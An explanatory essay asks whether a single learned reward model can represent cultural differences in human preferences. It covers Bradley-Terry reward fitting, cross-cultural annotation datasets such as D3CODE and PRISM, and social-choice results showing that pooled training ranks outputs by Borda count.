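# Whether a Single Learned Reward Model Can Represent Cultural Variation in Human Preferences

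## Reward models, cultures, and three readings of the question

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or generated pictures. It learns from human judgements, usually choices between two outputs, and developers use it to pick the best of several outputs or to train another model. Chatbots and image generators tuned this way have users all over the world, but far fewer people supply the judgements, and they may judge an output quite differently from someone who grew up elsewhere.

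*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a test of image models, describes, for example, a guest at a celebration in Japan who presents a ceramic plate with four koi fish on it. A Japanese host would find the plate offensive because the Japanese word for four, *shi*, sounds the same as the word for death. Three fish would carry no special meaning. Many people and institutions in Japan avoid any number containing a four, according to Scroope's *Japanese Culture*, a guide for Australian readers. American shoppers don't face this taboo, and Milk Street's listing *Miya Nekotori Cat Dishes* offers a gift box of four small dishes from Japan. Not everyone in Japan minds equally either, since Time Out Tokyo's *How to Give Like a Tokyoite* suggests that the taboo has weakened.

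Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a housewarming present for a couple, and a reward model has to score each of the chatbot's two suggestions, a set of four plates and a set of five. Someone in Osaka who thinks about the number will pick the set of five, while someone in Ohio may well pick the set of four because it suits a small table.

### From prompts to a score

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

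Collecting preference data starts with prompts, such as the request for a present. One or more models generate several outputs for each prompt, and an annotator sees some of them (the candidate set) with written instructions on how to judge. The annotator marks one output as better than another, and the prompt, the two outputs and the mark together make a preference pair. As Lambert points out, the chosen output is only better than the alternatives shown, so it need not be good. If every suggestion in the candidate set came in fours, the labels would contain no information about the number four. Annotators also often disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time.

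To turn such pairs into scores, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of the text and puts out one number. They fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ given prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

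If the five plates score 1.4 and the four plates 0.4, the gap is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about a 73% chance that an annotator picks the five plates. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score has no meaning on its own.

Training adjusts the model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

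$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

When the score gap is 1 in favour of the five plates, an annotator who chose the five adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who chose the four adds 1.31. The less expected label also changes the scores more. If many annotators judge the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share who chose each output. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same fit for models that generate images. When 73 in 100 annotators choose the five plates, the best gap is therefore about 1. The formula does not include who the 73 were, so they could be a random sample of the annotators or all the annotators from Japan.

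Developers use the fitted score in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In policy training, the reward model scores outputs from the generating model (the policy), and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Users of the resulting chatbot don't see the scores, but it tends to give the kind of answer that scored well, such as suggesting five plates.

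In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied the whole process to culture. They took 1,636 written norms from three existing datasets and had language models turn them into social scenes, each ending in a question. The scenes did not state the norm, so a model had to infer it from the setting. Filtering left 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures. Language models of various sizes answered them, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the relevant norm and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The team paired answers to the same question that had different scores, then fitted two reward models to these preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

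When the larger reward model chose among 16 answers, the average mark on the team's own test was 3.92, compared with 3.60 for a random pick. The marks came from the same AI judge that had labelled the training pairs, though the reward model also did better than random on a second benchmark with its own marking scheme. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, which supports the marking. The training set represents a culture as a list of written norms, as applied by one AI model, and those norms are only as authoritative as the three datasets they come from.

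### Scores, classes and verdicts

The CRISP project contains all the types of output rater that matter, not all of which are reward models in this sense. Its main model is a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number that is useful for ranking answers to the same question and for little else. If both suggested presents would offend the couple, the developer can use the scores to see which would offend less, but the scale has no threshold below which a present is offensive.

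A classifier sorts inputs into labelled kinds, or gives the probability of each, without needing a second output for comparison. Yuan and colleagues trained one to label answers as "grounded" or "ungrounded" in the relevant norm, and used the probability of "grounded" as an extra reward during policy training. A classifier's 0.73 is the probability that a label fits one output, while a Bradley-Terry 0.73 is the probability that one output is preferred to another.

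GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the marks, is a generative judge, a language model that reads instructions and gives its verdict in words or numbers. A developer can change its standard without any training by rewriting the instructions, for instance to add a norm. Lambert reports that generative judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models. But they are cheap, and many developers use them to label preference pairs, so a scalar model may have been trained to reproduce a generative judge's verdicts.

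### Culture, norm and preference

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers that test language models on culture and found that none explicitly defined the word. When the papers imply a definition, it is usually something like the way of life that sets one group of people apart from others. This definition works for reward models, provided that "way of life" includes shared meanings as well as visible customs, because the problem with the koi plate is entirely about what the number means.

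A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what people should or should not do, such as the expectation that one does not give presents in fours. A preference is what a particular person would choose or likes better. The two can differ. For example, a woman in Osaka may like the set of four best and buy it for her own kitchen, but never give it to a neighbour. The survey quotes a description of culture by the sociologist Talcott Parsons that also distinguishes how people should behave from what they want to do.

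Preference pairs blur the distinction between likings and norms because they record both in the same form. An annotator asked "which answer do you prefer?" may report a liking, while one asked "which answer is more appropriate?" may report a norm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions, within a cultural context and often in a hurry. Lambert notes that some behavioural economists go further and doubt that a measured preference shows what a person values at all. They think it may indirectly reflect other things, including perceived norms and duties.

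Most datasets use country or language to represent culture because these are easier to record than a way of life. Of 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted, 37 used geographical region as a stand-in for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. The reasons are mostly practical. Cultures have no official membership list, but annotators can state their nationality, recruitment platforms can find people by country, and international value surveys already report results by country. Yerukola and colleagues, who recruited annotators in 16 countries, defend using countries because people in a country share a history and lived experience, though they acknowledge that culture crosses borders. Culture also varies within a country, so a label such as "Japan" is at best an average over people who may disagree. In *CultureMINE*, a survey of over 375 papers, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues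 (2026) say that such stand-ins make large datasets feasible but lose some depth and precision compared with frameworks from social science.

### What "a single model" can mean

On the plainest reading, a single model scores outputs the same way for everybody. Such a culture-blind model computes $r(x,y)$ from the prompt $x$ and the output $y$ alone, so the four plates get the same score whoever receives them. It is culture-blind only in that no culture is specified as a separate input. If the user writes that the couple live in Osaka, that fact is part of $x$ and can change the score.

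A culture-conditioned model is also a single network, but it takes the culture as an additional input and computes $r(x,y,c)$. The reward model of Yuan and colleagues, for example, takes the culture along with the scene and the question. Such a model can rank the same two presents in one order for Japan and in the opposite order for the United States.

One can also call a system "single" when it holds several culture-specific scores, $r_{\text{Japan}}(x,y)$, $r_{\text{US}}(x,y)$ and so on, each from a model trained for one culture, with a rule for choosing among the scores or combining them. Formally, this system can represent nothing that a conditioned network cannot, because any set of separate scores can be written as one function of $x$, $y$ and $c$. In practice, a conditioned network shares what it learns across cultures, which helps where data are scarce but may also let the largest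 group in the data influence the scores for other cultures. Separate models avoid that influence, but each needs enough data of its own. Both designs require someone to decide which culture applies to a given user, a decision that a culture-blind model does not require anyone to make explicitly.

### What "represent" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a reward model represents a culture if it ranks outputs as members of that culture would. Researchers can test this by counting how often the model picks the same output as annotators from the culture. Because members disagree among themselves, the standard is in effect the majority's choice.

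In a stricter sense, a model represents cultural variation only if it predicts how opinion divides within each culture. If 80 of 100 Japanese annotators choose the five plates and only 35 of 100 American annotators do, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of about 1.4 for Japan and about −0.6 for the United States. A model with a gap of 3 for Japan ranks the options correctly but predicts 95% agreement when only 80% agree. Chakraborty and colleagues draw a related distinction between predicting how a culture's members answer value surveys and behaving in agreement with that culture's values. A system could do one without the other.

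Representing several cultures at once can also mean finding an output that all of them accept, even if it is nobody's favourite, perhaps a single serving bowl. This is a problem of collective choice, and no formula for fitting data settles it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Pooling everyone's preference pairs into one reward model also applies a rule for combining preferences, which Conitzer and colleagues call opaque or flawed, since nobody chose it as a way of settling disagreements.

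Finally, a model could represent a culture as a delegate represents a constituency, by speaking for it, so that others can rightly take the model's verdict as the culture's own. Accuracy alone does not give a model that standing, just as predicting an election correctly does not entitle a pollster to speak for the voters. In discussing how to choose whose feedback counts, Conitzer and colleagues consider letting the people affected vote for representatives or delegate their say to others, which differs from drawing a good sample.

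Whether a single model can represent cultural variation depends on which of these senses is meant. Casper and colleagues list as a fundamental limit of RLHF that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans". They argue that when feedback from many people is combined into one reward model that treats their differences as noise, the majority's preferences win. This objection applies to a score fitted to pooled labels without regard to culture. A model that receives the culture as an input is a different case, as is a model that only predicts how a population will split.

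## How far judgements differ between cultures and within them

The koi plate shows that people from two cultures can judge the same thing differently, but not how often they do. If people in the same country disagree about as much as people from different countries, telling a reward model the user's country would help little. Two large datasets, one of offensive comments and one of chatbot replies, help measure these differences, and cross-cultural psychology provides some estimates for comparison.

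### Offensive comments in eight regions

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements of offensive language from 4,309 people in 21 countries, all of whom said they read English well. It grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Each participant rated about 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The comments are not typical of what people write online, because half came mainly from comments that had divided earlier annotators, and another 40% mention a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation.

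*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same data and found significant differences in average rating between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Participants in the Arab countries gave the highest average, 1.19 on a scale that starts at 0, and those in Oceania and the Sinosphere gave the lowest, 0.80. Age, gender and social status did not account for the differences. The regional differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who received a definition of "extremely offensive".

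Regions judge differently on average, but the gap is small compared with the spread of ratings within each region. The standard deviation was 1.48 in the Arab countries and 1.22 in the Sinosphere, so the largest gap between regions, 0.39, is less than a third of a standard deviation. Some of that spread exists because some comments are much nastier than others.

Individual countries stand out more than regions do. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2, and China averaged below 0.6. China's low average may be partly due to its annotators' ages. More than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country.

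Davani and colleagues also split the variance in the ratings by source. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%, so individual differences explained about eleven times as much of the variance as country and region combined.

It is tempting to conclude that a reward model can ignore culture, but these shares do not measure quite the right thing. Write the rating that person $p$ in country $k$ gives to comment $i$ as

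$$y_{pi} = m + a_i + c_k + b_p + d_{ki} + f_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how offensive people in general find the comment, $c_k$ is how strict the country is across all comments, and $b_p$ is how strict the person is compared with compatriots. The term $d_{ki}$ is the country's particular reaction to this comment, $f_{pi}$ is the person's own particular reaction, and $e_{pi}$ is noise. As the team describes its model, the 2.9% and the 39.5% refer to $c_k$ and $b_p$, that is, to general strictness. But a reward model learns from comparisons, and when one person compares two outputs, general strictness cancels:

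$$y_{p1} - y_{p2} = (a_1 - a_2) + (d_{k1} - d_{k2}) + (f_{p1} - f_{p2}) + (e_{p1} - e_{p2}).$$

A reward model would therefore have to learn $d_{ki}$, the particular things that a culture judges differently. In the published figures, $d_{ki}$ is part of the remaining 57%, mixed with the differences between comments, individual reactions and noise. General strictness does matter for a classifier that blocks everything above a fixed threshold, because it determines how much gets blocked.

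Variance shares also depend on which items the researchers choose. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses tweets that annotators labelled as sexist or not. It attributes 92% of the variance to differences between tweets, which leaves 8% for the annotators' demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. One group can therefore differ greatly from another even when demographics explain little of the total variance.

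A more direct sign of $d_{ki}$ is whether people in a region agree with each other more than with outsiders. In D3CODE, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 with people from other regions. In Sub-Saharan Africa, agreement within the region was 1.36 times agreement with outsiders, so raters there share something that outsiders lack, but in the Sinosphere the ratio was 1.00. Even in the most cohesive regions, agreement about these deliberately divisive comments was only slightly above chance.

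Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on six moral concerns and found that two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), accounted for part of the statistical link between region and rating. Ratings were 0.14 points higher for each point a participant scored above their country's average on Care, and 0.05 points higher for each point on Purity. The country's average on either concern had no significant effect, which the team takes as a sign that individual values matter more. This is less clear for Care, because the estimate for the country average was larger than the individual one, at 0.27, and with only 21 countries a real effect can easily miss significance.

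These estimates do not show what fraction of the disagreement would disappear if everyone held the same values. D3CODE offers a rough comparison, because Davani and colleagues also sorted the participants into six groups by moral profile, regardless of where they lived. Members of one group agreed with each other more (0.18) than people in any region did, while members of another agreed less (0.07). Moral profile is therefore not generally better than region for finding people who judge alike.

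### Chatbot replies and the people who rate them

Reward models for chatbots have to score far more than insults. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI system. Then 1,396 of them held conversations with language models, usually six each. Some conversations could be on any subject, some were about the participant's own values, and some were about a subject that people around the participant disagreed on. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

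The 75 countries are unevenly represented. People born in the United States or the United Kingdom make up 42% of the participants, because the team recruited samples there to match the census. Only nine participants were born in Japan and four in China. About 65% of participants described themselves as white.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often their replies beat those of other models, then repeated the ranking for separate groups. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, and claude-2 did the opposite. The regional shifts could be due to chance, since PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa. When the team drew random samples of 100 participants from the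 whole dataset, almost any of the top ten models could rank highly.

The same data show how much people within one country differ. Participants in the United States chose their most popular model first only 45% of the time when its reply was among the four they saw. Picking at random would give 25%, so their preferences do overlap somewhat.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM by comparing replies that the same person rated for the same prompt. This controls for the topic and for how generously each person rates. The model that wrote a reply, its position on the screen and twelve features of its text, such as length, together explained about 26% of the remaining variation in ratings. The rest must come from qualities the features miss, individual taste and noise. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length and several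 other features. But adding information about the person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11.

That result is weaker evidence for shared taste than it looks. Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, too few to estimate individual tastes well, and a model cannot make good use of a poorly estimated taste. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that, on five datasets from annotators in the United States, language models could not learn to predict a person's ratings from demographics alone, but did much better when they learned from examples of that person's own ratings. Much of the variation within a country evidently does not follow the categories that surveys record.

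### Values and moral rules across countries

Psychologists have studied for longer how much people differ between and within countries, mostly with questionnaires about values. *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) compared several large international surveys and found that countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter most. Most of the variation was between individuals in the same country. Values concerning conformity were the best candidates for values that people in a country share and that set them apart from people elsewhere. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies and estimated that about 80% of the variation in cultural values is within countries.

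These estimates usually count careless or inconsistent answers as variation between individuals, so they probably overstate real disagreement within countries. They also depend on which questions are asked. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines how closely language models' answers match those of individual Europeans. With one set of questions, country alone explained at least as much of the variation in that match as 15 social and demographic factors together, for every model tested. With another set, country explained far less for most models. The paper suggests that answers about current issues may reflect a country's political climate and media, while abstract questions can make people who would disagree in practice look alike. The chatbot replies that people rate are about specific matters, so abstract surveys may understate how much country affects those ratings.

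*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is probably the best-known evidence that moral judgements follow cultural lines. The researchers used an online game in which players decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and sorted countries by their average choices into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Players everywhere tended to spare more people over fewer and humans over animals. The clusters differed mainly in how strong such preferences were. For example, the preference for sparing the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

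The players chose to take part and were disproportionately young men, so they do not represent their countries. Clustering country averages also hides the spread inside each country, and two clusters can look well separated even when most of their members' judgements overlap. The game also made players choose between, say, a man and a woman. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people answer that the car should treat both equally, and most did. The same objection applies to preference pairs.

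In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's property. The judgement was positive in all but one of 962 cases. This is good evidence that societies have some moral judgements in common. But the search covered only behaviours that the researchers' theory predicted people would approve of, and approval of each behaviour separately does not settle which should come first when two conflict. For example, two societies can approve of both helping relatives and respecting property, yet rank the possible answers differently when a user asks whether to report a brother's theft.

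### Local custom, values and noise

Two annotators may disagree because one lacks a fact about local custom, because one answered carelessly, or because they hold different values. A developer can supply the missing fact and average out careless answers, but neither remedy works for a difference in values.

The koi plate example is mostly a matter of local custom. An annotator in Ohio who picks the set of four for a couple in Osaka probably does not know that "four" can sound like "death" in Japanese. If someone told her, she would probably switch to the set of five, since she too thinks a present should not remind people of death. D3CODE may contain similar cases. One comment that divided the regions taunts "trumpers" about a scandal, and a reader who does not follow American politics may not see whom it insults. Participants could answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in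 the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa did so for about 2% of comments, compared with 6% in North America and Western Europe. This seems odd, because the comments were in English. Perhaps some participants in the first two regions missed the references in a comment but rated it anyway.

Another D3CODE comment asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". One reader may share the belief behind it, and another may think the comment demeans gay people. Both understand it, but they differ in values, so learning more about anyone's customs would not make them agree.

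The best evidence on noise in individual scores comes from accidental repeats in PRISM. In 44 cases, two or three models gave a participant identical replies to the same message, and the participant's scores for them differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. In 40 other cases, different participants sent the same message and received the same reply, and their scores differed by 35.4 points on average. For example, three participants asked whether God exists and scored the answer "yes" at 71, 17 and 17. Scores for the same reply therefore vary far more between people than within one person.

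But not all of that disagreement is about values. Eight participants who said hello and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores from 21 to 100. Differences in values are unlikely to explain that range. Some of them probably use the slider differently, which the term $b_p$ represents in the equation above, and this difference cancels in a preference pair. The 5.8 points are also a low estimate of noise, because the participants scored the identical replies in the same sitting, usually on the same screen.

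Choices can be noisier than those scores suggest. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk with four models at once, then rate and rank the four conversations. The conversation a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. A reward model may therefore fail to predict a person's choice because the person's answers are inconsistent, rather than because it has missed something about their culture.

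Researchers can separate these sources by planning repeated ratings. To estimate the noise, $e_{pi}$, they can ask the same person about the same pair of outputs again some weeks later. They can also ask many people in each country about the same pair, to see whether the countries differ by more than individual taste and noise would produce. If they then explain the relevant custom and ask again, and the gap between countries closes, the gap came from differences in knowledge of the custom rather than different values.

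The number of raters per region matters a great deal. D3CODE lists three comments, including the ones about "trumpers" and "God's law", as those with the highest disagreement across regions. In each case, the majority found the comment offensive in four regions and not offensive in the other four. Suppose that opinion on a comment is evenly split everywhere and that three people rate it in each region. Each region's majority is then equally likely to go either way, and the eight regions split four to four 27% of the time. Many of the 4,554 comments could therefore divide the regions this way without any cultural difference. With 100 raters per region, the standard error of each region's share would fall from about 29 percentage points to 5, and a split of 65% against 35% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

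Without repeats, a developer has to guess which surprising labels are mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to a country's labels when a general reward model strongly disagrees with them, partly because such labels are more likely to be errors. This is reasonable for careless clicks, but a taboo that hardly anyone outside a country knows about would produce the same kind of label, and the method would play down what was most distinctive about that country.

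### Country averages and the people behind them

Davani and colleagues note that country labels obscure cultures within a country, such as India's many subcultures and Australia's Aboriginal cultures, and that a country's data reflect whoever tends to do annotation work there. Both D3CODE and PRISM recruited people who use online panels and read English. Such people in Cairo and Hanoi may well be more alike than the two cities' residents in general, so these datasets may understate the differences between countries.

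Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people using nationally representative samples from five countries and found wide variation within each country. Countries also differ from one another, and the differences may be large on particular matters such as the number four. A reward model that never learns these differences will sometimes reward advice that is bad for many people at once.

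Learning the differences between cultures solves only part of the problem. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people in one country prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and 45 of every 100 in another do. A model given the country will match the majority in both, scoring the blunt answer higher in the first and the gentle one higher in the second, but it will be wrong for 40 of every 100 people in the first country and 45 in the second. Where preferences vary more within countries than between them, a model of a culture's typical preferences will misrepresent many of its members.

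## What one culture-blind score can express when cultures disagree

Casper and colleagues' objection, that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, comes down to a short argument. Applied to the two presents, it has three premises:

1. Most people in Japan rank the set of five plates above the set of four, and most people in the United States rank them the other way round.
2. The score depends only on the prompt and the output, and neither reveals the culture.
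3. A model represents a culture only if it ranks outputs as most members of that culture do.

The model must score the five plates higher to represent Japan and the four plates higher to represent the United States. No pair of scores does both, so no culture-blind score can represent both cultures. More data or a larger network would not help, because the contradiction does not depend on how the model learned its scores. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is false in some cases.

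### When the premises fail

Cultures often rank options in the same order and differ only in degree, as the country clusters in the Moral Machine experiment mostly did. If 80% of Japanese annotators and 55% of American annotators choose the five plates, a score that ranks the five plates first agrees with both majorities, but no single gap between the two options' scores can match both percentages.

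The input may also reveal the culture. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was. The researchers started with a public dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the input did not state which criterion applied. Most of the helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests, while most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a single model could distinguish the two kinds and apply the right criterion to each.

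To hide the criterion properly, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested models on 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots, each with a safe and a harmful answer. A model trained on all the relabelled data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness labels alone. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on helpfulness labels alone.

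A prompt can reveal a culture through its language or the name of a city or holiday. These clues help only if people from that culture labelled such prompts. If annotators in Ohio label a request about a couple in Osaka, the model learns what people in Ohio think would suit that couple. Many prompts contain no clue, such as a request in English for a wedding toast. A developer can then supply the culture as a separate input, which removes the contradiction between labels from different cultures, but the model is no longer culture-blind.

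Representing several cultures may mean finding a compromise instead of reproducing each culture's ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an output worth 2 to everyone with an output worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies the two halves' values favours the first output, by 4 to 3. A single score can rank this compromise first without contradiction. Whether the usual training does so depends on how it combines the labels.

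### How much a group must lose

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a version of the impossibility argument that also puts a lower limit on the damage. They divide annotators into groups, where group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the labels and has its own preference probabilities $p_u$. Each output has a list of numerical features, of total size at most $D$, and a group's taste is a set of weights $\phi_u$ on those features. The pooled model does not see the groups. With unlimited data, the theorem assumes, it learns weights $\phi$ that reproduce the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares of the labels. These weights differ from the group's own by at least

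$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ measures how unusual group $u$ is. With another group $j$ as a reference point, $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1) between $p_u$ and $p_j$, minus the largest distance between $p_j$ and the distribution of any group other than $u$. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be positive. With only two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between them.

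The main theorem concerns the policy trained on the pooled reward. The "alignment gap" is how much worse this policy does, by group $u$'s own reward, than a policy trained for that group alone, after subtracting the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The theorem states that

$$\text{gap} \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\kappa^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight of the drift penalty, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L$ is a further constant. The guaranteed loss is larger for groups with unusual preferences and for groups that supply few labels. If two groups supply 60% and 40% of the labels, the factor $1-\eta_u$ is 0.4 for the larger group and 0.6 for the smaller, so even the majority loses something. A heavy drift penalty shrinks the bound, because it keeps every policy close to the original model whatever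 the reward.

This proves there is a loss, but the loss may be tiny. If some features duplicate others, $\lambda$ is zero and so is the bound. The condition on $\varepsilon$ also excludes some obvious conflicts. If three cultures are all equally far apart, $\varepsilon$ is zero whichever culture one starts from, so the theorem does not guarantee a loss for any of them, even if they rank the outputs in three different orders.

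In an experiment with film reviews, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues created a majority that cared only that the text was positive and a minority that cared only that it was short. The policy trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored length, although short positive text would have pleased everyone. Pooled training can therefore lose a minority's preference even when nobody opposes it, a failure the impossibility argument cannot explain.

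### Pooled training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which outputs a pooled model puts first. They proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model with a fixed prompt, the equivalent is the chance that a random annotator prefers output $y$ to a randomly drawn alternative $z$:

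$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the compared outputs are drawn. Under the theorem, $r(y) > r(y')$ exactly when $B(y) > B(y')$, assuming unlimited labels and a model that can give each output any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared. The proof by Halpern and colleagues allows some outputs to appear more often than others, as long as the two outputs in a pair are drawn independently from $D$.

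The proof is short. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change to one output's score does not change the loss. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss shows that this happens when the output's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

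Suppose a user's manager has made a mistake in a presentation, and the user asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could suggest correcting her in the meeting, telling her in private afterwards, or saying nothing. Culture A supplies 60% of the annotators, who all rank correcting her in the meeting first, then telling her in private, then saying nothing. Culture B supplies the other 40%, who all rank telling her in private first, then saying nothing, then correcting her in the meeting. If each pair of answers is compared equally often, the win rates and fitted scores are as follows.

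| Answer | Against "meeting" | Against "private" | Against "nothing" | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Private | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Nothing | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The fitted scores rank the private answer first and imply that only 42% of annotators prefer the meeting to it, when 60% do. If the developer removes "nothing" from the candidate set, the meeting comes first, so the presence of an answer that nobody ranks first determines which of the other two wins. The example also shows a weakness in the MaxMin-RLHF theorem, which assumes that one set of scores can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that usually no set of scores can, even if each group on its own follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

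People can reasonably disagree about whether the private answer should win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which three of five voters rank the colour blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. The paper presents this result as counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda favours outputs acceptable to many people over outputs preferred by a narrow majority. By that standard the private answer is a good compromise, since it is culture A's second choice and culture B's first. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic criticism that Borda rewards blandness.

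A more serious problem is that the winner depends on which outputs the annotators happen to see. Let $s$ be the share of "nothing" among the sampled answers. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the Borda counts differ by

$$B(\text{meeting}) - B(\text{private}) = 0.1 - 0.5\,s.$$

The private answer scores highest if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are "nothing", and the meeting scores highest if fewer are, even though the annotators' opinions are the same in both cases. With a language model that rarely suggests "nothing", the reward model would therefore favour the meeting, culture A's first choice.

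Shirali and colleagues tested how often this matters using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option, then calculated how the Borda ranking would change if some options came up more often than others. Varying these frequencies could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136. The surveys were American and offered a few fixed options, whereas a chatbot can produce any number of answers.

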